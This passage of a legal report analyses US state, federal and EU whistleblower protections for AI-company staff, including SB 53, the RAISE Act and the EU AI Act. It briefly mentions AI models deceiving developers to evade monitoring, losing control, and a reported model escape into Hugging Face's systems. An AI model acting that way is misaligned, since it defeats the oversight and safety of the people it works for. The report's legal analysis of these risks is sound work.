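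The law covers current and former employees and many independent contractors. They can report to a supervisor or to a "public body", which includes Congress, the courts, police and government agencies at every level. Before going to a public body, the worker must normally try in good faith to tell the employer and give it a reasonable chance to fix the problem. This duty does not apply if the danger is imminent and serious, or if the worker reasonably believes that the supervisor already knows and will not act. In the test case, managers may well have seen the dangerous result and decided to continue. If so, the engineer could go straight to an agency.

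It is unclear how dangerous a model must be for the law to protect someone who reports it. Under the older text, a New York appeals court held that an employer's failure to check job applicants' immigration status created no substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, according to the summary on Leagle. An engineer would have a much stronger case if a model had helped a tester plan an attack on a hospital's computers. Bullock and Arnold think similar wording in a proposed federal bill would probably not protect warnings about highly speculative future harms. An engineer would do better to describe what the model did and who it could hurt than to argue that the technology might one day escape control.

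Under Section 740, a court can order the worker to pay the employer's legal fees if the claim had no basis in law or fact. The section probably does not help someone who works entirely in California, even if their employer also has an office in New York.

### Proving why the company acted

Sarbanes-Oxley and section 1102.5 both use the *contributing-factor test*. The worker has to prove only that the disclosure played some part in the punishment, on the ordinary civil standard of "more likely than not". The employer then has to show by "clear and convincing evidence", a higher standard, that it would have done the same without the disclosure. Morrison Foerster's *Supreme Court Reverses Second Circuit in Favor of Whistleblower Plaintiff* (2024) notes that about a dozen other federal whistleblower statutes use the same test.

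Wallen Lawson's case shows how much the test can matter. Lawson, a sales manager unrelated to the Fidelity case, complained that his supervisor had told him to tint unsold paint the wrong colour. Stores would then have to sell it at a discount, and the manufacturer would not have to buy it back. The company later fired Lawson, who had often missed his sales targets. A trial judge rejected his claim because he could not show that poor performance was a *pretext*, a false reason that hid the real one.

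Writing for California's Supreme Court in *Lawson v. PPG Architectural Finishes, Inc.*, Justice Kruger (2022) explained that this was the wrong test. Lawson could have been a poor salesman and still have lost his job partly because of his complaints. Under section 1102.6, which sets the burdens of proof for these claims, he did not have to disprove the company's reason. This matters just as much for an AI engineer, because an employer that wants to remove someone can often find a real fault in their work.

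The federal version of the test has been less settled. Trevor Murray, a strategist at the bank UBS, said the bank had fired him for reporting pressure to skew his research. He won at trial, but an appeals court threw out the verdict because the jury had not been required to find that UBS meant to retaliate. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed that decision in 2024. According to SCOTUSblog's *Murray v. UBS Securities, LLC*, a worker must prove that the report was a contributing factor but need not prove "retaliatory intent".

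Murray still lost his verdict in February 2025, when the federal appeals court for New York, the Second Circuit (2025), rejected the trial judge's explanation that a contributing factor is one that "tended to affect in any way" the decision. The court ruled that these words allowed jurors to find for Murray because whistleblowing tends to lead to dismissal, even if they had not decided whether his own report led to his. The ruling cancelled an award of $903,300, plus $1.77 million in legal costs, according to Insurance Journal (2025).

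In his *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2025), Murray told the Supreme Court that eight other appeals courts had adopted the broader definition that the Second Circuit rejected. He also argued that the ruling would stop workers from relying on evidence such as close timing and what the employer knew, according to the ABA Banking Journal (2025). This seems overstated, since a jury can still infer an actual cause from such evidence. But the ruling gives employers in New York another argument that suspicious timing is not enough. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case on November 24, 2025, according to SCOTUSblog. The Ninth Circuit, which covers California, had used the broader definition in a 2018 case under a related statute, so the same evidence may provide stronger support for a claim in San Francisco than in New York.

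California has also made retaliation easier to prove. Under SB 497, in force since 2024, the law presumes retaliation if an employer punishes a worker within 90 days of protected activity. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 497 (Smallwood-Cuevas)* (2023) explains that the worker then has to show only that the employer knew of the activity and took action against them. The employer can rebut the presumption with evidence of another reason. In the committee's example, a company that catches a worker stealing the day after a complaint can still fire them, but has to produce evidence of the theft.

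The presumption appears in section 98.6, which covers conduct that section 1102.5 protects, so an engineer would be wise to claim under both sections. Some lawyers describe the presumption as part of section 1102.5, as the National Law Review's *New California Law Makes It Easier for Employees to Establish Retaliation Claims* (2023) does.

State Senator Smallwood-Cuevas, who wrote the bill, said that California's Labor Commissioner, who handles these complaints, had dismissed just over 90% of retaliation claims, largely because workers had to prove their employer's motive with much less information than the employer had. Some of those claims may have been dismissed because they were weak. Business groups objected that courts already consider timing, and that a gap of nearly three months between a complaint and a punishment may not be strong evidence of retaliation, especially if the worker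 received a raise or promotion in between. A company can also avoid the bill's 90-day rule by waiting until day 91 to act.

### The dismissal at OpenAI

OpenAI dismissed Ryan Beiermeister, the vice president in charge of its product policy team, in January 2026, as *The Wall Street Journal* first reported. Landymore reports in *OpenAI Fires Top Safety Exec Who Opposed ChatGPT’s “Adult Mode”* that she had told colleagues she opposed a plan to allow sexually explicit conversations with ChatGPT. She also thought that the company's safeguards against child-exploitation content were too weak and that it could not adequately keep adult material away from teenagers.

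OpenAI dismissed her after a leave of absence, alleging that she had discriminated against a male employee on the basis of sex. She called the allegation "absolutely false". The company said that she had made valuable contributions and that her departure was unrelated to the concerns she had raised there.

If Beiermeister brought a claim under section 1102.5, she would first have to show that she had reported something the law covers. Opposing an adult product is not in itself a report of lawbreaking. Her concerns about child exploitation might qualify if she reasonably believed that the company was breaking a law, such as those on child sexual abuse material. It is unclear from the press accounts whether her concerns met that standard, or whether the people she told had authority to act.

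Gizmodo's *OpenAI Safety VP Reportedly Fired for Sexual Discrimination Against Her Male Colleague* notes that OpenAI's chief executive announced the adult mode in October 2025, and that the dismissal apparently came in early January. This timing is suggestive, but the 90 days would run from her own protected report, and the date of that report is not public.

Even with the presumption in her favor, OpenAI could argue that it fired her because of the discrimination complaint. If the complaint was genuine and serious, the company might have fired her even if she had not objected. If managers went looking for a complaint after she objected, or usually gave other people a warning for similar conduct, a jury might conclude that her objections contributed to the firing. The useful evidence would be the date of the complaint, the decision-makers' messages to each other, and how the company handled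 similar cases. OpenAI holds nearly all of this evidence, and a worker normally has to start a legal case to get it. Without it, outsiders cannot tell which account is right.

### Warnings that are part of the job

Beiermeister's team developed rules and safeguards for OpenAI's products, so objecting to weak safeguards was arguably part of her work. Lawyers call this *duty speech*. Some courts have refused to protect it under various whistleblower laws, reasoning that an employee who reports a problem as part of their duties is just doing their job. At AI companies, this approach would deny protection to many of the people best placed to find a danger, including safety researchers, security staff and internal testers.

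California's section 1102.5 applies whether or not disclosing the information is part of the employee's job duties, and New York's section 740 has a similar clause. California's model jury instructions, in Justia's *CACI No. 4603. Whistleblower Protection* (2012), include a sentence that judges can use to tell jurors this. Section 806 of Sarbanes-Oxley does not mention job duties, but the Labor Department's review board has refused to read an exception for them into the law.

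Even with these rules, a claim can be hard to prove in practice when a tester sends managers several warnings a week, most of them about ordinary faults. If the company later fires the tester, the managers can plausibly say they saw nothing unusual in the warning the claim is based on. An engineer who thinks a result shows lawbreaking is in a stronger position if they say so in writing, and explain why, than if they enter it in the usual bug tracker.

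### Visas and unvested shares

A retaliation claim may succeed too late to help someone on a work visa. Workers on H-1B visas, the most common kind for skilled workers, generally have up to 60 days after losing a job to find a new sponsor, change their immigration status or leave the country. The Labor Department can take 180 days over a Sarbanes-Oxley complaint before the worker may go to court.

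New York law treats reporting a worker's suspected immigration status to the authorities, or threatening to, as retaliation. That would cover an explicit threat, but an employer can cause the same harm by ending the job that the worker's visa depends on. An order that keeps or restores the job during the case would be more useful. Under Sarbanes-Oxley, OSHA can order reinstatement if it finds reasonable cause to believe that the company retaliated, even while the company contests the finding. Gitau and colleagues note that California's Labor Commissioner can also ask a court for a temporary order. Both routes require an investigation first, and 60 days is a short time to complete one.

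Unvested shares raise a different problem, because the worker has not earned them and cannot prove what they would have been worth. Sarbanes-Oxley provides for "all relief necessary to make the employee whole", which gives a worker good grounds to claim them. Dodd-Frank doubles back pay but does not specify whether back pay includes shares. Gitau and colleagues describe the case law as limited and contested. They cite *Shah v. Skillz*, in which a California appeals court held that stock options are not wages, though this does not rule out every other way of recovering their value.

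Shares make up about half of a typical engineer's pay at Anthropic, so an award based on salary alone could leave out a very large loss. Such an award would also do little to deter the employer. Gitau and colleagues compare a $600,000 payment with the $6 billion a year that a company might spend on stock compensation. Because Anthropic's shares are now listed and have a public price, its engineers can value the loss more easily than staff at a private developer can.

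### The engineer's claim under each statute

Suppose the engineer still works for the developer, reports the dangerous test result to a permitted recipient, and then loses their job. The table is for an engineer who works in the state whose law they use. California's deadline comes from its general rules on lawsuits.

| Statute | Permitted recipients | Time to file | Version A: the published safety report conceals the result | Version B: the company has broken no clear rule |
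|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarbanes-Oxley, section 806 | Supervisor or internal investigator, federal agency, Congress | 180 days | Probably protects, if the developer is listed and the report may have misled investors | Does not protect |
| Dodd-Frank | SEC | Usually six years | Probably protects, listed or not, if the report may have misled investors | Does not protect |
| California, section 1102.5 | Supervisor or internal investigator, government agency | Usually three years | Probably protects | Does not protect |
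| New York, section 740 | Supervisor, public body | Two years | Protects | Protects, if the danger is substantial and specific |

The engineer's claim in Version A could still fail. Bullock and Arnold describe a similar case, in which a company misrepresents its test results after finding that a model can carry out devastating cyberattacks. In mid-2025, they considered it highly uncertain whether the company's conduct would be illegal, and doubtful that an employee who reported it could do anything about being fired. Their doubt is reasonable, but the engineer does not have to prove that the company broke the law, only to have reasonably believed that it did. A false statement about safety is specific evidence to support that belief.

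In version B, the engineer's protection depends heavily on where they work. In New York they have a claim, but without the contributing-factor test or the heavy burden of proof that California places on employers. In California they get those rules only if they can first identify a law the company may have broken. Section 1102.5 covers violations of any state statute, so each new duty California imposes on AI developers also widens what their staff can safely report. SB 53, the state's 2025 law on frontier AI, created several such duties.

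## State laws on frontier AI: California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, was the first of three state laws aimed at the companies that train the most capable AI models. It requires developers to publish their safety rules and forbids them from misleading people about catastrophic risk, so any employee who sees a company hide such a danger can usually report a violation of state law. It also lets employees who work on safety risks report a catastrophic danger even if no law has been broken. New York's RAISE Act has no whistleblower protections. Illinois's SB 315 largely copies California's, though an older Illinois statute covers more people.

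### Which companies SB 53 covers

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The count includes any later training the developer adds to an existing model. A *large* frontier developer also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, counting its affiliates. Most of the publication duties fall on large developers, but the ban on retaliation applies to all frontier developers.

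Outsiders can estimate revenue more easily than computing power, which companies often do not disclose. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* (2026) found only two publicly known frontier developers in January 2026, OpenAI and xAI, and counted only OpenAI as large. METR (2026), whose comparison also includes the newer Illinois law, lists OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI among the companies these laws cover. METR's list is probably the better guide now. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are all well above the revenue threshold, while xAI's position depends partly on which affiliates count.

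California's Department of Technology must recommend by January 1, 2027 whether to update these definitions. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) lists the choice of which companies to cover among the decisions that will shape how the law works.

### How a hidden danger becomes a violation

SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to:

- publish a framework that explains how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk, and follow it;
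- publish a report with each new frontier model, summarizing its assessments of catastrophic risk and their results;
- send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models, normally every three months.

Every frontier developer, large or small, must also report critical safety incidents to that office within 15 days. If an incident puts people in imminent danger, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. No frontier developer may make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models.

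In version A of the test case, the engineer's tests showed that a model could give expert help with making a biological weapon, but the published report says the tests found no such ability. The company has probably made a false statement about catastrophic risk, and it has left a required result out of its report. Any employee can report this to a government agency or a manager under section 1102.5, California's general whistleblower law. According to the Institute for Law & AI, employees previously had no protection for correcting what a company says about its safety framework, and they now have it only when they go to the authorities or to people inside the company.

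Because SB 53 requires a company to follow its framework, breaking a promise in the framework is also a violation. If a framework promises extra safeguards for any model that passes a certain test, and managers release such a model without them, an employee can report the breach, even though SB 53 does not forbid the release of a dangerous model. One drawback is that companies have a reason to keep their promises vague.

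Some concealed dangers still fall outside these rules. A false statement is lawful if the company made it in good faith and it was reasonable at the time, so the company could argue that it thought the test was faulty. The engineer would still be protected if they had reasonable cause to suspect a violation. Companies may also redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, as long as they describe what kind of information they removed and why. The ban on false statements covers only catastrophic risk and, for large developers, compliance with the framework. A company that hid evidence of its chatbot encouraging users to harm themselves would probably not be breaking this law, though it might be breaking another.

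### Dangers that break no law

In version B, the company has told no lie and kept to its framework. SB 53 then protects only a *covered employee*, which it defines as an employee "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". For this purpose, a critical safety incident is any of four events:

- someone gains access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it works, or changes or steals them, and this causes injury, death or property damage;
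- a catastrophic risk causes actual harm;
- a developer loses control of a model and someone is hurt or killed;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, argues that staff should be able to report concerns that don't involve such dramatic events. However, the employee only needs a job that involves dealing with the risk of an incident, even if none has happened.

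It is not entirely clear which jobs the act covers. The Institute for Law & AI notes that a broad reading could include anyone who works on information security, because they help prevent unauthorized access to model weights. A narrow reading might include only safety team members who work on catastrophic risks. The act requires courts to interpret it liberally, which favours the broad reading. An engineer who tests models for dangerous abilities is almost certainly covered, but one who designs the chat interface and sees the same result in a shared document probably isn't.

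A covered employee can report to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a person with authority over them, or another covered employee who has authority to investigate or correct the problem. Telling a journalist is not protected, even in an emergency. The list also omits the Office of Emergency Services, although developers send their incident reports there. Luskin and the Institute for Law & AI doubt whether "federal authority" includes members of Congress, so an engineer would be safer going to an agency first.

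The new section protects covered employees more strongly than section 1102.5 does. It bars contracts, as well as workplace rules and policies, that prevent a protected report, so a confidentiality agreement cannot stop the engineer in version B from warning the Attorney General. It also lacks section 1102.5's trade-secret exception, so a covered employee who gives the Attorney General the full test log seems safer than a colleague who has to rely on the older law.

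SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal agency.

### More than 50 people, or more than $1 billion

Even a covered employee in version B needs reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. A *catastrophic risk* is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of the following:

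- gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage. The definition also excludes risks from information that people could easily find elsewhere, and from lawful activity by the federal government. Luskin criticizes the government exclusion, pointing out that lawful atomic tests in Nevada harmed people's health.

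The whistleblower sections are broader than the publication duties in one way, because they cover dangers from any general-purpose model a frontier developer builds, including models too small to count as frontier models.

The Institute for Law & AI points out that a foreseeable risk of 49 deaths would not meet the threshold. On a literal reading, a risk of exactly 50 would not meet it either. But the law counts serious injuries together with deaths, so an attack likely to kill 49 people and badly injure two more would qualify. The engineer also doesn't need to predict the exact toll. If a model could help someone release poison gas in a crowded station, the engineer could reasonably fear more than 50 casualties even if their best estimate was 49.

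The bigger problem is that the engineer has to think about casualty estimates at all. The institute expects the threshold to discourage people, because a worried employee who cannot put a number on the danger may not report it. It contrasts California's law with New York's, which can protect a warning of significant harm to even one person.

Harms spread over many incidents are harder to fit within the definition. If a model, acting without human oversight, stole $2 million from each of 600 companies over a year, the total would be $1.2 billion and theft is on the list, but a court might treat each theft as a separate incident. The employee would have to argue that the whole campaign was one incident. Bad medical advice that killed one patient in each of 300 hospitals would fit even less well, because no single incident would be large enough and medical error is not on the list.

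The list also leaves out most cyberattacks that people direct. If a criminal used a model to shut down a city's hospitals, the danger might not qualify, even if many patients died. In New York, an engineer who warned of the same attack would have a good argument that it posed a substantial and specific danger.

In July 2026, an OpenAI model escaped into Hugging Face's systems. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reported that SB 53 did not cover the hack. This is partly because the law generally requires a developer that loses control of a model to report it only if someone is hurt, the damage is catastrophic, or the model deceived the developer in a way that increased catastrophic risk. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a broader bill, SB 1047, before signing SB 53. Scott Wiener, the legislator who wrote both, considers the narrower scope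 a mistake.

An employee who had foreseen the escape might have had more protection than this suggests, because the whistleblower section concerns what could happen. A covered employee could have argued that an unsupervised model attacking other companies' computers might foreseeably cause more than $1 billion in damage. Whether that fear was reasonable would depend on the model's capabilities and which systems it could reach.

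### Reporting inside the company

A large frontier developer must give covered employees a reasonable way to raise these concerns anonymously within the company. It must give the person who made the report monthly updates on its investigation and any action it has taken. It must also share the reports and its responses at least once a quarter with its officers and directors, except any whom the report accuses of wrongdoing.

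The Institute for Law & AI thinks companies will often be able to work out who wrote an anonymous report, especially if only a small group can use the channel, and SB 53 does not expressly forbid them to try. The law also does not define a "reasonable" channel, so a company could put its own lawyers in charge, even though their duty is to the company.

An employee may use the channel if they believe in good faith that a danger exists, but SB 53 forbids retaliation only if they had reasonable cause for that belief. An engineer who honestly but carelessly misread a test result could therefore use the channel properly, lose their anonymity, and have no claim if the company fired them.

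Covered employees can instead call the Attorney General's existing whistleblower hotline. Luskin and the Institute for Law & AI both criticize SB 53 for not guaranteeing confidentiality to people who report outside the company. Older law partly addresses this by requiring the Attorney General to keep the identities of the caller and employer confidential during the initial review of a hotline call, according to *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. SB 53 also exempts covered employees' reports from disclosure under the state's public records law. The Attorney General may share the reports with the Legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, but must first strongly consider the risks to trade secrets and security.

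### What retaliation costs a developer

SB 53 allows penalties of up to $1 million when a large frontier developer, meaning one with over $500 million in revenue, makes a false statement, fails to publish a required document, fails to report an incident or breaks its own framework. These penalties don't cover retaliation. The Institute for Law & AI puts the state's penalty for retaliating against a whistleblower at no more than $10,000 per violation, under Labor Code provisions that SB 53 left unchanged. The maximum penalty for hiding a test result could therefore be 100 times the maximum for firing the person who reported it.

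A lawsuit by the employee is a more serious deterrent. SB 53 uses the same contributing-factor test as section 1102.5, so the company again needs clear and convincing evidence to rebut the claim. If the employee wins, a court can order the company to pay their legal fees.

A covered employee can also ask a court for a temporary order while the case continues, without waiting for an agency to investigate. The employee must show reasonable cause to believe the company broke the law, and the judge must consider whether refusing the order would discourage colleagues from speaking up. The order stays in force during an appeal. Such an order could be especially valuable to someone who has about 60 days after losing a job to keep a work visa. The Institute for Law & AI notes that other employees who report violations of SB 53 can seek similar orders under California's general whistleblower law.

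Luskin complains that SB 53 does not spell out rights to back pay, compensation or punitive damages, and predicts long disputes over what an employee can recover. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector*, assumes that covered employees can seek damages. The firm's view is supported by the act's statement that its remedies add to those in other state laws, but an employee may have to pay a lawyer to establish a right to damages. Luskin also notes that SB 53 permits arbitration clauses.

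### What lawmakers removed

Earlier drafts of SB 53 would have protected more people. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, lawmakers narrowed the bill to meet opponents' concerns. They removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, dropped independent audits that would have begun in 2030, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. They also raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) argues that the late changes weakened safeguards that critics of the industry had sought.

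The removal of contractors matters because developers often hire them to attack models to find weaknesses, or to run safety tests. Some contractors may still have a claim. Greenberg Traurig points to California's broad definition of an employee and its rules on joint employers, and the Institute for Law & AI thinks full-time contractors on long assignments could argue that they are employees. A developer would answer that the Legislature considered protecting contractors and decided against it. That is a good argument against covering contractors in general, but it is weaker when California law already treats the person as an employee.

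Ganz and Koch write in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI — but asks a lot in return* that lawmakers also cut protection for outside evaluators at the last minute. They mainly object that the law leaves too much to individuals. A developer has to report an incident after serious harm occurs, but does not have to report the details of a new risk it discovers before then. If the company stays silent, a covered employee may have to risk their career to warn anyone.

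Even so, Ganz and Koch say the law gives some employees "unprecedented rights" to report catastrophic risks, and the Institute for Law & AI considers it a great improvement on what California had before. Their praise is easiest to justify in version A, where an ordinary employee can now point to specific duties and needs no special job title. Winshell's word "illusion" is too strong for that case, but it is closer to the truth in version B, where the engineer needs the right job and evidence of danger on an extraordinary scale.

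### New York and Illinois

The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the three state laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The laws define a frontier developer and a catastrophic risk in nearly the same way, but differ considerably on whistleblowers.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's law in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027. The enacted text, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, has no whistleblower section. The original bill had one, but lawmakers removed it in an earlier round of amendments, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

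An engineer in New York can still rely on section 740 of the state's Labor Law, which already covers reports of substantial and specific dangers even when no rule has been broken. The RAISE Act makes some of those claims easier by adding duties that the engineer can report a developer for breaching. For example, a developer must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours and may not mislead people about catastrophic risk. The act also creates an office in the Department of Financial Services that will take incident reports from the public. The act itself does not prohibit a company from punishing an employee who uses it, so the engineer would need to meet section 740's conditions for protection.

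Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) also takes effect on January 1, 2027. Its whistleblower section closely follows California's. It protects the same covered employees, requires the same anonymous reporting channel, and adds the state's emergency management agency to the permitted recipients of reports. But it leaves out California's provisions on legal fees, the burden of proof and temporary court orders. The act also specifies that it gives private individuals no right to sue over violations.

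A punished employee in Illinois would therefore probably rely on the state's Whistleblower Act, which protects all employees. An employee needs only a good-faith belief that their employer is breaking the law or creating a substantial and specific danger, and can report it to a government agency, supervisor or board member. In version B, this older statute is much more useful than the AI law because it doesn't require a threat to more than 50 people.

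SB 315 also amends the Whistleblower Act to forbid retaliation against employees who in good faith disclose a violation of the new AI law. Unlike the act's main provisions, this one does not specify who must receive the disclosure. An employee who told a reporter could therefore argue that they are protected, though a court might decide that lawmakers did not intend such a large change.

SB 315 appears to contain a drafting mistake. It exempts covered employees' reports from the state's public records law, but refers to reports made under section 30, while the whistleblower protections are in section 20. Unless lawmakers correct this or another exemption applies, someone might be able to request the reports.

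The table shows what protects an engineer in version B once all three AI laws are in force.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main protection | SB 53 | Labor Law, section 740 | Whistleblower Act |
| Who can report | Covered employees | Employees and many contractors | All employees |
| Danger required | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage, in one incident of a listed kind | Substantial and specific danger to public health or safety | Substantial and specific danger to employees, public health or safety |
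| Belief required | Reasonable | Reasonable | Good faith |

### Use of the laws so far

There is little public evidence yet of anyone using SB 53's whistleblower protections. The three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in October 2026 may have been covered employees, given their jobs. They would also have to show that they reported a catastrophic risk or a violation to a permitted recipient, and that the report contributed to their dismissal.

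California has been more active in responding to the incidents themselves. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face incident in August 2026 and subpoenaed OpenAI in late September, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). He sued the company on November 15. The department's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) says the suit accuses OpenAI of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring.

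The suit could help future whistleblowers even if it doesn't involve retaliation. If a court finds that careless testing breaks an existing law, any employee in California could report similar conduct under section 1102.5, regardless of their job or how many people were at risk. Some cases that now look like version B would then involve a violation.

The first official figures are due by January 1, 2027, when the Attorney General must give the Legislature and the governor an anonymized summary of reports from covered employees. The law does not require the Attorney General to count reports from anyone else.

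## European Union whistleblower law and the AI Act

The European Union's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 protects people who report breaches of law, and since August 2, 2026 it has covered breaches of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. Under certain conditions, it protects workers who take their evidence to a newspaper, which none of the American retaliation statutes described so far clearly does. The Directive doesn't cover dangers that break no rule, but the AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to reduce serious risks, which makes many dangers breaches of law. The Directive doesn't protect people who work in the United States under American contracts, which leaves out most staff of American developers.

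### Who can report, and what

An EU directive sets out what each member state's law must achieve, and workers normally bring claims under that national law. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019) sets minimum standards, which countries may exceed.

The Directive covers a much wider range of people than California's SB 53. It protects anyone who learned of a breach through work, including employees, self-employed contractors, shareholders, directors, trainees and people who work for suppliers. It also protects former staff and job applicants. The contractors whom California's lawmakers left out of SB 53 would therefore have protection in the EU. The ban on retaliation extends to colleagues and relatives, and to *facilitators*, who help a whistleblower in confidence. Koivula and Koch, who wrote a guide to the Directive for people at AI companies, note that only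 individuals can be facilitators, so a support organization does not qualify.

A *breach* is an act or omission that violates EU law in one of the areas the Directive lists, such as product safety, consumer protection, financial markets, privacy and network security. Conduct that follows the wording of the rules but defeats their purpose also counts. Workers can also report a reasonable suspicion that a breach is very likely to happen, or that someone is trying to conceal one.

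As in most of the American statutes, a reasonable belief is enough, but the worker must reasonably believe both that the information is true and that it falls within the Directive's scope. People who knowingly report false information can face penalties. The Directive leaves national rules on classified information in place, so it would not protect an engineer who revealed classified details of a military contract.

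### Reporting to the company or an authority

Companies with 50 or more workers must have an internal reporting channel. The company must acknowledge a report within seven days, give it to an impartial person or department, and tell the worker within three months of the acknowledgement what it has done or plans to do. Each country decides whether companies and authorities must accept anonymous reports. Someone who reports anonymously is still protected if their employer later identifies them.

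Workers can also report directly to a public authority, which has the same seven days to acknowledge the report, and three months to give feedback, or six in justified cases. The Directive requires governments to encourage internal reporting first where it is safe and likely to work, but doesn't make it a condition of protection. New York's section 740, by contrast, normally requires workers to try to notify their employer first.

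### The burden of proof and immunity from lawsuits

In a retaliation case, the worker must establish that they made a report and suffered harm. The court must then presume that the harm was retaliation, and the employer has to prove that it had "duly justified grounds" for its action. The Directive sets no time limit on this presumption, whereas California's similar one applies only when the employer acts within 90 days. An employer could still argue that it did not know about the report.

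Retaliation includes dismissal, bad references and industry-wide blacklisting. Blacklisting is a concern for AI safety researchers because only a handful of companies build frontier models.

The Directive also gives whistleblowers much broader immunity than the American trade-secret exception. A worker who follows the Directive's rules has not broken any restriction on disclosure and incurs no liability "of any kind" for the report. The immunity covers claims for breach of secrecy, disclosure of trade secrets, copyright infringement and defamation. It also covers how the worker obtained the documents, unless obtaining them was itself a crime, such as hacking. A separate EU directive helps protect other critics from abusive lawsuits.

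Under the Directive, workers cannot sign these rights away, even in an arbitration agreement made before the dispute. A company therefore could not use such an agreement to enforce silence about a protected disclosure, as Meta has tried to do with Sarah Wynn-Williams's memoir.

The main limit is that the worker must have reasonable grounds to believe that the disclosure was necessary to reveal the breach. An engineer who hands over the log of a concealed test should meet this condition, but one who also copies the model's weights probably would not, since the log was enough to reveal the breach.

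### When a worker can go to the press

The Directive protects a public disclosure in any of three situations:

- The worker has reported to an authority, with or without trying the company first, and nobody took appropriate action within the deadline.
- The worker reasonably believes that the breach may be an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, such as an emergency or a risk of irreversible damage.
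- The worker reasonably believes that reporting to an authority would risk retaliation or would probably achieve little, for example because someone might destroy the evidence or because the authority is colluding with the company.

Under the first rule, an engineer whose manager ignores a warning must report it to an authority and wait three months, or perhaps six, before going to a reporter. A developer could release a model and replace it with a newer one in that time.

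The second rule is more useful when a release is close. Suppose a company plans to breach its legal duties by publishing the weights of a model that gives expert help with biological weapons. The company cannot recall weights that people have downloaded, so the engineer could reasonably call the damage irreversible. That argument would be harder to make about a model that might escape human control in several years.

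An engineer might invoke the third rule by arguing that the authority does not understand frontier AI. This would be risky, because the Directive's examples concern hidden evidence and collusion, and a court might not treat a lack of expertise the same way.

These rules go further than New York's section 740, which does not cover reports to the press. But the New York law can protect someone who warns of a danger that breaks no law, while the Directive requires the report to concern a breach, even in an emergency. Koivula and Koch add that each country has implemented the right to go public differently, often with restrictions that make it a last resort.

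### The link to the AI Act

Article 87 of the AI Act applies the EU Whistleblower Directive to reports of infringements of the Act (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 87 Reporting of Infringements and Protection of Reporting Persons*). The European Commission said in November 2025 that protection against retaliation for such reports would start on August 2, 2026 (Law Society Gazette, *EU sets up whistleblower tool for AI Act*, 2025).

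On the same day, the Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce the Act's rules on *general-purpose models*, which can perform many different tasks. The office can demand documents and access to models, order a company to reduce a risk, and in serious cases have a model withdrawn. It can also fine a developer up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

The Digital Omnibus, which amended the AI Act in July 2026, did not change the August 2 date. It postponed the main rules on high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028, but WSGR Data Advisor, a publication of the law firm Wilson Sonsini, confirms that it did not affect the start of enforcement for general-purpose models. FaceUp, a company that sells whistleblowing software, also lists Article 87 as applying from August 2, alongside the postponed dates.

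People who reported breaches of the Act before then are in a weaker position. The Commission warned that they had no legal protection if their employer retaliated against them for breaking a confidentiality agreement, according to Creatives Unite's *Commission launches Whistleblower Tool for AI Act*. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), which supports people who raise concerns at AI companies, argues in *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025) that the AI Act is a product-safety law, which would mean the Directive already covered it. An engineer punished for an early report could make the same argument in court, but might not win.

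### How a danger becomes a breach

The Act's strictest duties apply to general-purpose models with *systemic risk*, a risk of large-scale harm from a model's advanced capabilities. The Act presumes this risk when training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold for a frontier model. Developers of these models must evaluate them, assess and reduce their systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models against cyberattacks.

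The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) gives examples of the risks that developers must address, including chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. SB 53 requires someone who reports a danger that breaks no law to estimate whether more than 50 people could be hurt, but an engineer reporting under the EU rules does not have to make that estimate.

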